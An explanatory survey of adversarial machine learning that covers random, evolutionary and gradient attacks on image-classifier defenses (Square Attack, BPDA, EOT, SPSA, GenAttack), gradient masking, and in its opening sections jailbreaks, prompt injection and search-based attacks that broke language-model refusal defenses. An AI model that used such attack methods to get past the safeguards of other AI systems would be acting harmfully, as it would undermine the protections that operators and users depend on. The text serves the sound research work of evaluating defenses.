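# Simple Random and Evolutionary Search Against Machine-Learning Defenses

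## What attacks, defenses and simple search are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on trained models and defenses against them. Many attacks leave the model unchanged and alter only its input, such as some pixels of a photograph or some words of a request. An attacker can calculate the change from the model's internal mathematics, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. Since about 2018, researchers have repeatedly found defenses that withstand calculated changes but fail against random trial and error, even though calculation seems much the stronger approach.

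One example is Logit Squeezing, a training method that penalizes a classifier for producing large output scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested it on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier still got 70.6% of the images right after one run of the usual gradient attack, but only 2.6% after a program changed the brightness of randomly placed squares and kept only the changes that helped the attack. The gradient attack needed up to 10,000 restarts to bring accuracy down to 5.0%. So the defense was weak, but one run of the more sophisticated gradient attack mostly failed to show it.

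Something similar happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defenses, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their designers' own tests. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. (Evolutionary search was only one of the methods in that study, and many of the original tests had used fixed lists of old attacks, so simple search can't take all the credit.)

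### Attacks on classifiers

An image classifier gives every possible class a score and picks the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. More exactly, take an image $x$ with correct class $y$, and write $f_k$ for the score of class $k$. An altered image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

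and if $\hat{x}$ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. The subscript $p$ says how to measure the change. With $\ell_\infty$, the size of the change is the largest change to any single pixel value; with $\ell_2$, it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, so a large change in one spot uses up the allowance for the rest. The Logit Squeezing test used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, which let every pixel move by up to 30% of the range from black to white.

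The limit is a rough way to ensure that a person would still see the same thing. It also determines what counts as breaking a defense. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), if a defense's designers claim robustness up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, an attack on it must stay below 1.5.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack has altered each one within the limit. The 70.6% and 2.6% above are robust accuracies of the same classifier under different attacks, so a robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

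The best-known defense is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $L$ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the trainer attacks the current model, trains it on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. Mądry's group reached a robust accuracy above 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, against the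 strongest attacks they tried. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still lists adversarial training among the most promising defenses, though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Attacks on language models

Developers give language models refusal training, which teaches them to turn down harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the user is usually the victim: a third party plants text in a web page, email or file, and the model, on reading it, does the third party's task in place of the user's. (Vassilev's group also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users themselves. In what follows, prompt injection means the planted kind.)

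Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targets on which an attack works within its budget. This measure is less clearly defined than robust accuracy because there is generally no $\epsilon$ for text, and a person or another program has to judge whether a reply really complies with a harmful request.

Adversarial training is also used on language models, in a looser form. The developers of a model called R2D2 trained it to refuse harmful requests that come with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an attacker adds at the end. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports an attack on R2D2 in which the researchers' standard prompt had little success, with or without random search. A handwritten prompt with a different structure succeeded 90% of the time, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%. Most of the attack's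 success therefore came from human insight in writing the prompt, rather than from random search.

### What the attacker can see

Which attacks are possible depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr's group distinguishes three levels of access:

- **Full access (white-box).** The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients.
- **Scores only.** The attacker can send inputs and read the model's score for every class or, with a language model, for every possible next token (the word fragments that such models read and write).
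- **Final outputs only.** The attacker gets the chosen label or the finished text and nothing else.

Gradient attacks need full access to the target, or to a similar model on which the attacker can prepare the input. Random search needs only scores. Blind guessing works even when the attacker sees only final outputs, because the attacker only has to recognize a success. An attacker who sees only text can still get scores by asking another model to rate how close each reply came to success.

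An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model (the statement of what the attacker knows and can do) should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

A query is one run of the attacked system on one input, and an attack's effort is usually measured in queries. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defense is no more robust if it only slows an attack from one second to ten. That seems right for research on whether a defense works, but the added effort can matter to the operator of a public service. Vassilev's group lists a cap on each user's queries among the possible protections.

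### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard gradient attack on image classifiers. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells the attacker, for every pixel at once, whether making it brighter or darker would make the model more wrong. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
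2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel has gone past the limit, pull it back to the limit. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again from another random point.

As a formula, one step is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection.

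Researchers had a decent reason to treat PGD as the main attack a defense had to withstand. Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods would rarely find them. Gradients can also be useless to an attacker even when harmful inputs lie nearby, which researchers call gradient masking.

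Mądry's group expected attackers without gradients to do worse than attackers with them. They tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, and their networks kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. These results are good evidence about transferred examples but weak evidence about a search that queries the target model thousands of times.

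### Three grades of simple search

Blind sampling, the simplest method, draws independent random candidates until one works, or draws $N$ of them and keeps the best (best-of-N). Earlier results don't affect later draws. In the older optimization literature, *Progressive Global Random Search of Continuous Functions* (Devroye, 1978) uses the term "crude search" for drawing independent points and keeping the one with the lowest function value.

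Random search adds one piece of memory, the best input so far:

```
x = starting input
best = score(x)
repeat until success or out of queries:
    y = x plus a small random change, kept within the limit
    s = score(y)
    if s < best:
        x = y
        best = s
```

For a classifier, the score can be its output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. When this difference drops below zero, the classifier has misclassified the input and the attack ends.

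This loop is slightly older than its usual citation, a 1963 work by the engineer L. A. Rastrigin, whom Andriushchenko's group credits. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed a random method for tuning systems with many parameters and described a device to carry it out. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, name R. L. Anderson as an earlier source.

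Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, alters or combines the better ones, drops the worse ones and repeats. The alterations need not be purely random. In the version Nasr's group used, a language model suggested them, so that version is "simple" only in a loose sense.

The methods differ mainly in how much feedback they use. Blind sampling uses none until the end, random search makes one comparison per query, evolutionary search compares candidates across a whole pool, and PGD uses a direction for every pixel at every step. Some methods fall in between. Devroye's algorithm rules out a sphere around each bad point already tried, and a single number sets how large the spheres are. When that number is zero, the algorithm becomes crude search. Crudeness is therefore a matter of degree, and an attack that people describe as random may use a fair amount of information.

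More feedback doesn't always improve a search. A search that takes small steps from its best point can get stuck where every nearby change makes things worse, and Solis and Wets note that for any such method, it is easy to construct a problem that traps it. Blind sampling over the whole space can't get stuck this way, but it can take too long to be practical.

### The chance of success in N tries

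For blind sampling it is easy to work out how long. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time when the wording varies at random, so each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.1\%$. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% in 100 tries and about 63% in 1,000. To reach 95%, the attacker needs about 3,000 tries. If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 tries give a chance of only 0.1%, and the attacker needs a method that learns from its failures.

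Brooks (1958) used this kind of elementary probability in *A Discussion of Random Methods for Seeking Maxima* to calculate how many random trials an experimenter needs. Solis and Wets extend it to searches that learn from earlier tries. If every try has a chance of at least $m$ of landing in the target region, the chance that all $k$ tries miss is at most $(1-m)^k$. They add that people who resort to random search seldom know such an $m$. The simple formula also assumes one fixed $p$, but in practice $p$ varies a lot between requests.

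The defender has the same problem. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the defender can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of $p$ above about 0.3%. Another attacker with 1,000 tries of the same kind might still have a good chance of succeeding, and the calculation doesn't apply to tries of a different kind.

### Why attacks cannot certify a defense

A model's true robust accuracy is its accuracy when every image gets the worst change that the limit allows. A real attack finds only some of these changes, so the accuracy it measures is equal to or above the true figure. Running more or stronger attacks can lower this estimate but not raise it. In the Logit Squeezing case, 70.6% was a correct upper bound, but it would have been wrong to read it as the true robust accuracy.

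*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares evaluating a defense to trying to prove that something is impossible. A claim of robustness covers every possible attacker, so one adversarial example is enough to refute it. Vassilev's group similarly says that current evaluations of language models may miss weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit.

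Certifying a model's robustness requires a proof that covers every input within the limit. Such methods exist for some classifiers, but Vassilev et al. note that they either reduce accuracy or require a lot of computation. For most defenses, the evidence of robustness is that a set of attacks failed, so its strength depends on how good those attacks were.

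## Image defenses of 2018 that stopped gradient attacks only

Before 2018, researchers usually supported an image defense by showing that strong gradient attacks failed against it. Early that year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*) and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*) independently retested recent defenses and found that most had survived only because the attacks were poor. Many of the defenses made the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, but inputs within the perturbation limit could still fool it.

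Athalye's group mostly repaired the gradients and attacked again, while Uesato's group broke some of the defenses without using gradients. This difference matters for any claim about simple search, because a defense that a gradient-free attack can break may be just as easy to break with a repaired gradient attack.

### Gradient masking in a one-pixel image

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking". Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a masked gradient may be too small or too noisy, or may point in the wrong direction. Goodfellow's simplest example is a staircase function, which rounds the input before the rest of the model processes it.

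A toy version shows the effect. Take an image with a single pixel of brightness $x$, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a classifier that should call it dark. The classifier rounds $x$ up to the next tenth and then computes a margin, its score for "dark" minus its score for "light":

$$F(x) = 0.51 - \frac{\lceil 10x \rceil}{10}.$$

If the margin is positive, the answer is "dark". The original image has $x = 0.42$, which rounds up to 0.5, so the margin is 0.01 and the classifier is right. The attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.1, to any value from 0.32 to 0.52.

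At 0.42 the gradient is zero, because a tiny change, such as to 0.4201, still rounds up to 0.5. The gradient is also zero everywhere else except at the edges between steps. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so it never moves. An evaluator who started PGD from the original image would report that the classifier had withstood the attack.

But every value above 0.50 rounds up to 0.6, where the margin is −0.09 and the classifier answers "light". These values fill a tenth of the allowed range. A blind guess therefore succeeds 10% of the time, and 29 guesses find an error with a probability of about 95%. (PGD with random restarts does equally well here, since each restart amounts to one blind guess.)

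The attacker can also estimate the slope by comparing two points:

$$\frac{F(x + \delta) - F(x - \delta)}{2\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, both points lie on the same step, so the estimate is zero. With $\delta = 0.09$, the two margins are −0.09 and 0.11, and the estimate is about −1.1, close to the slope of −1 that the classifier would have without rounding. Masking can therefore also defeat gradient-free methods if their trial changes are too small. Andriushchenko and colleagues make the same point about attacks that estimate gradients from finite differences.

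A real classifier can include such a staircase with almost no harm to its performance. Goodfellow's version has 255 steps, which only reduces the input to the 8-bit precision of an ordinary image file. His paper criticizes CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at randomly sampled points. Every gradient sampled from this model would be zero, so the score would indicate that the model is highly robust.

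Masking can also be unintentional. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes models trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. The training degraded the models' gradients instead of making the models robust, so single-step attacks computed directly on them did worse than attacks transferred from other models. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* found something similar with defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the model's response near its training images. A one-step gradient attack on the distilled model failed, but when the researchers trained a substitute model on the distilled model's answers and attacked the substitute, the resulting images fooled both models.

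### The three kinds and their repairs

Athalye's group used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defense is built. They distinguished three kinds.

Gradients are **shattered** when they don't exist or are wrong, usually because the defense includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as the rounding in the toy example or JPEG compression. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) fixes this. To compute a gradient, software first runs the model forward on the input and then works backward through its operations. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the operation with a smooth one that behaves similarly.

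Many of these defenses clean up an image with some function $g$ and pass the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can pretend on the way back that $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x) \big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}.$$

In the toy example, this means computing the margin with rounding but its slope without rounding, which gives −1. PGD then brightens the pixel in steps of 0.02, and on the fifth step it reaches 0.52 and the model makes an error. The repaired gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than a normal attack. Athalye's group also found that replacing the operation in both the forward and backward passes worked much less well, or not at all, because the attack then targets a different model.

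**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that act at random, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next. The repair, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages over many draws. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

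where $t$ is a random transformation from the set $T$ that the defense uses. The attacker samples some transformations at each step and moves in the average direction.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defenses that run a long computation before classifying, such as an optimization loop that repeatedly feeds its output back in. The gradient shrinks toward zero or grows out of control as the software works back through the loop. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, or by using BPDA.

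### How the ICLR 2018 defenses fared

Athalye's group applied these repairs to defenses accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They took every paper that claimed robustness against attackers with full access, except two that offered proofs, which left nine. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients, and the group broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

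| Defense | What it does | Kind of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags images whose distances to their neighbors look unusual | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
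| Random resizing and padding | Changes image size and borders at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward ones that a generative model finds likely | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one that a generator can produce | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The datasets and perturbation limits differ, so the last column isn't a ranking.

Thermometer encoding seemed robust to its designers because they tested it with a weak attack. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Gradients can't pass through this code, so the designers built a special attack, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then trained the model against that attack and measured 80%. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% without this training and 30% with it. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same perturbation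 limit, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye's group attribute this to training against an attack that was too weak.

The designers of random resizing dismissed an attack that averages over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT averaged over a sample of the patterns and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when the attackers counted a success only if the classifier got an image wrong all ten times.

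Athalye's group only partly broke Defense-GAN. They found images that the generator could produce exactly and that still fooled the classifier, so a perfect version of the defense would have passed them through unchanged. The actual defense searched imperfectly for the nearest image the generator could produce, which altered the attack images enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. A BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of the images.

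LID, which its designers had not proposed as a defense, was the only one broken without repaired gradients. Athalye's group ignored the detector and ran a gradient attack on the plain classifier, continuing until it was very confident in the wrong answer. The detector classified 97% of the resulting images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. None of the seven breaks depended on random or evolutionary search.

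The other two defenses both used adversarial training. The group found no sign of obfuscated gradients in either and could not lower their robustness below what their designers had claimed.

### Slopes estimated from random changes

Uesato and colleagues used the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true risk and the lower risk that a particular attack measures. They advised asking whether an evaluation would find harmful inputs if any existed.

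To measure the gap, they used an optimization method from 1992 called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It needs only the model's scores:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ that has $+1$ or $-1$ for every pixel value.
2. Run the model on $x + \delta v$ and on $x - \delta v$.
3. Divide the difference between the two margins by $2\delta$ and multiply it by $v$. This is one rough estimate of the gradient.
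4. Average the estimates from many random vectors, take a step that lowers the margin, and pull the image back within the limit.

The estimate works because the errors cancel. Suppose the margin is roughly linear nearby, with slope $s_j$ for pixel value $j$. Then the estimate for pixel value $k$ is

$$v_k \sum_j s_j v_j = s_k + \sum_{j \neq k} s_j v_j v_k.$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. Every term in the second sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum averages to zero, but it can be large for a single draw because an image has thousands of pixel values. SPSA therefore has to average over many draws, which takes many queries. Uesato's group used a batch of 8,192 at each step and up to 100 steps, so an attack could use more than 800,000 queries per image, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

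SPSA is therefore closer to a gradient attack with estimated gradients than to a strict random search. Its trial changes moved each pixel value up and down by 0.01, which is much less than the width of a step in the toy example but enough to span several steps of a 255-step staircase like Goodfellow's. An exact gradient on such a staircase would almost always be zero.

SPSA cut the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with changes of at most 2 points on the 255-point brightness scale. The 15% came from images prepared against the unprotected classifier, so the defense had already looked weak. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell further, from 75% to 10%, with changes of at most 8 points. PixelDefend was so slow that the group attacked only 100 images instead of their usual 1,000, and they warned that a longer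 attack might find more errors.

Uesato's group broke the other defenses in that study with gradient attacks. One defense, which had won a competition in 2017, used a trained network to remove adversarial noise. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet in its designers' test, but they had attacked only the classifier without the noise remover. Every part of the defense was differentiable, so Uesato's group ran ordinary PGD on the whole system, and accuracy fell to zero. Averaged gradients reduced accuracy under random resizing from 36% to about 1%. PGD also evaded a detector that had caught 99.7% of adversarial images, once the attackers added the detector's score to their objective.

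The group also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network, where they did not expect gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This test is a useful control because search should have beaten PGD here too if it were simply the better method.

### A genetic algorithm with six candidates

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used evolutionary search. Their goal was harder than causing just any error, because the classifier had to give a particular wrong label that they had picked at random. The algorithm works as follows:

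1. Make six copies of the image, each with random noise within the limit.
2. Score each copy by how strongly the classifier favors the wanted label over all the others.
3. If the best copy gets the wanted label, stop. Otherwise carry it over unchanged.
4. Fill the other five places with offspring. Each has two parents, drawn with a preference for high scores, and takes every pixel value from one parent or the other.
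5. Add random noise to some of the offspring's pixels, pull them back within the limit, and return to step 2.

The main result was a comparison with ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries, while ZOO needed about 2.06 million. On ImageNet, GenAttack always succeeded, with a median of 11,081 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 18% of the images.

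ZOO was a weak comparison, however. Two other new attacks, which estimate gradients more efficiently, needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on the same ImageNet classifier. GenAttack needed about 15% and 25% fewer. Much of its efficiency also came from outside the genetic algorithm. The basic version took 97,493 queries on ImageNet. The full version reduced that number by evolving a small pattern of noise and enlarging it to the size of the image, and by shrinking the random changes whenever progress stalled.

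Against defenses with masked gradients, the attack worked without any repairs:

| Defense | Largest pixel change allowed | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.05 | 93% | 95% |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% | 89% |
| Dropping pixels at random and rebuilding the image | 0.15 | 70% | not tested |

The limit of 0.15 is nearly five times the 0.031 that Athalye's group used for most of the CIFAR-10 defenses, so the lower two rows are weaker evidence than they look. For the random defense, the algorithm ran the classifier 32 times on every candidate and averaged the scores. This is the same idea as EOT, but without gradients, and it raised the median number of queries to about 188,000.

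On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded only 8% of the time against a defense that reduces the number of brightness levels, and 0% against JPEG compression. Alzantot's group concluded that many attacks based on gradient estimation cannot be directly applied to such defenses. This seems too strong, since SPSA also estimates gradients and had already reduced the accuracy of a JPEG defense to zero. ZOO probably failed because its trial changes are too small, as in the toy example. It changes one pixel value slightly, which rounding usually erases, while SPSA changes every pixel at once.

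### Rotations and shifts

In one case from this period, search beat gradient attacks even though the gradients were correct. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height, but not otherwise alter its pixels. The attacker therefore had only three numbers to choose, the angle and the two shifts.

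The researchers compared three methods. The gradient attack took 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three numbers, from a random start. The grid search tried 775 combinations, from 31 angles and five shifts in each direction. "Worst-of-10" tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging one, which is best-of-N with $N = 10$. The following figures are the accuracies of normally trained classifiers.

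| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets, and the difference was very large on CIFAR-10. On an ImageNet classifier trained with random rotations and shifts, the gradient attack did not lower accuracy, which was 66.05% with the attack and 65.96% without it.

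The researchers implemented the rotations and shifts so that exact gradients were available, and no defense was masking them. When they plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many small peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops, however low it is. Several restarts would presumably have narrowed the gap, but much of the attack's strength would then have come from random sampling.

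*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search found the most damaging rotations and shifts. Its finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the coarser grid had missed little.

The method works only because there are just three numbers to search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a grid with just two settings for each would have $2^{3072}$ points. The gradient is also a much better guide for pixel changes, as the random restarts by Mądry's group had suggested. Robustness to pixel changes didn't carry over to rotations. An MNIST classifier adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 98.7% on unaltered digits and 1.2% under the grid search.

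### Search against repaired gradients

When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack on the same model, something must be wrong with the gradient attack. An attacker with full access can run any search that an attacker with only queries can run, so the full-access result should never be worse. If it is, the evaluator has not found the best attack. Athalye's group therefore counted it as a warning sign when random sampling found errors that gradients had missed.

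In the few cases in 2018 where both methods had a fair chance, gradient attacks did as well as search or better, so the success of search against these defenses doesn't make it the stronger method. On PixelDefend, the gradient attack BPDA left 9% accuracy and the search attack SPSA left 10%, on the same dataset and with nearly the same perturbation limit. The two groups used different implementations, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful. On the adversarially trained network, PGD did four points better than SPSA. On an ImageNet classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models, GenAttack succeeded 95% of the time, while a standard gradient attack succeeded every time. Uesato's group described gradient-free optimizers as "orders of magnitude less efficient".

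*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image defenses, excluded models with zero gradients on the grounds that testing them requires gradient-free attacks, which perform less well. Otherwise, a defense could rise in the ranking just by forcing evaluators to use weaker attacks.

Search was more convenient than BPDA, which requires someone to find the component that breaks the gradient and choose a substitute for it. GenAttack needed no knowledge of the defense, and an attacker who could only send queries could have used it. This makes it very useful as a quick check for gradient masking. None of these methods used plain random search, which Andriushchenko's group later ran against defenses such as logit pairing.

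### Masking after 2018

Designers soon began testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, but the tests were often incomplete. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses whose designers had tried such attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

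Accidental gradient masking has also persisted. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. Some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and modifying the loss function restored the gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it. One compression model resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and query-only attacks. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks, so masking doesn't explain the robustness of every defense of this type.

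The best-documented recent case is a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with an unusual voting rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran a standard package of attacks, which left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 62%. PGD with 500 steps left it at 54%. They then replaced the voting rule with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the real defense, which cut accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the randomness cut it to 28%, and using more steps with a different loss cut it to 11%. All of these were gradient methods that existed by 2020.

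The first version of that report exaggerated the result because a bug let the attack exceed the perturbation limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang's group saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original defense.

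## Square Attack on image classifiers

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies plain random search to images. Two earlier attacks were even simpler. The one-pixel attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai changes a single pixel and picks its position and color by differential evolution, a form of evolutionary search that builds new candidates from the differences between old ones. SimBA, by Guo, Gardner and colleagues, is closer to random search. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as one for each pixel value, and tries a small step one way, then the other way if that doesn't help. The directions are independent, so later steps can't undo a bad one, and SimBA stops making progress once its accumulated changes reach the perturbation limit.

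### Stripes, then shrinking squares

For an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, Square Attack works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each color channel (red, green and blue) up or down by the full $\epsilon$, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each color channel, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and make that the change from the original image throughout the square.
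3. Run the classifier. If the margin between the correct class and its closest rival has fallen, keep the new square. Otherwise discard it.
4. Stop if the classifier is now wrong or the queries have run out. If not, return to step 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

Throughout the attack, nearly every pixel value differs from the original by the full limit. Andriushchenko's group had noticed that successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually produce such images, so they searched only among them. This leaves two options for each value instead of a continuous range.

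On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tries, so on an image 224 pixels wide, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3. The starting size is the attack's only setting, and performance is not very sensitive to it. Any value from 1.25% to 40% gave an average below 140 queries on the classifier the group used for tuning.

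The $\ell_2$ version needs an extra step because a single limit covers the total change across all pixels. It picks two random windows, erases the change in one, and uses the room this leaves under the limit to change the other.

### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 images, three undefended classifiers, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the share of images on which the attack failed and the average number of queries when it succeeded.

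| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |

SignHunter and Bandits both use queries to estimate properties of the gradient. SignHunter estimates only the gradient's signs, region by region, and came closest to Square Attack in average number of queries.

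On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images, before the search had started. The limit of 0.05 is large enough for a person to see the changes. With an imperceptible limit of 4/255, the attack still failed on only 0.3% of images for ResNet-50, but the average number of queries rose from 73 to 652.

The $\ell_2$ results were more mixed. On ResNet-50, Square Attack failed on 0.7% of the images and SimBA on 12.7%. On the images where every attack succeeded, Square Attack needed 287 queries on average and SimBA 563. SimBA's average over all its successes was slightly lower than Square Attack's (582 against 616), but it leaves out the hard images on which SimBA failed.

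When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label on Inception v3, the $\ell_\infty$ version of Square Attack always succeeded, with an average of 4,584 queries. The $\ell_2$ version failed on 33.5% of the images, more than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA (25.5%).

### How crude is it?

Andriushchenko's group also tested different versions of the attack to see which design choices mattered. All of the following versions eventually fooled ResNet-50 on every image, so the results differ only in the number of queries.

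| What each try changes | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own random signs | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per color channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| A square, each pixel with its own random signs | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| A rectangle, one sign per color channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| A square, one sign per color channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
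| A square, one sign per color channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The unstructured version in the top row needed more than five times as many queries as the finished attack. It would still have beaten Bandits on this classifier but lost clearly to SignHunter. Random search was therefore competitive without much design, but it needed the finished attack's design to come out ahead.

According to the group, squares work well because these classifiers begin by sliding small square filters over the image. A change affects a filter most when it fills the filter's whole window. Suppose the filter is 3 pixels wide and the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3 × 12 strip contains 10, and scattered pixels may contain none. The results in the table fit this explanation, though squares do only modestly better than rectangles.

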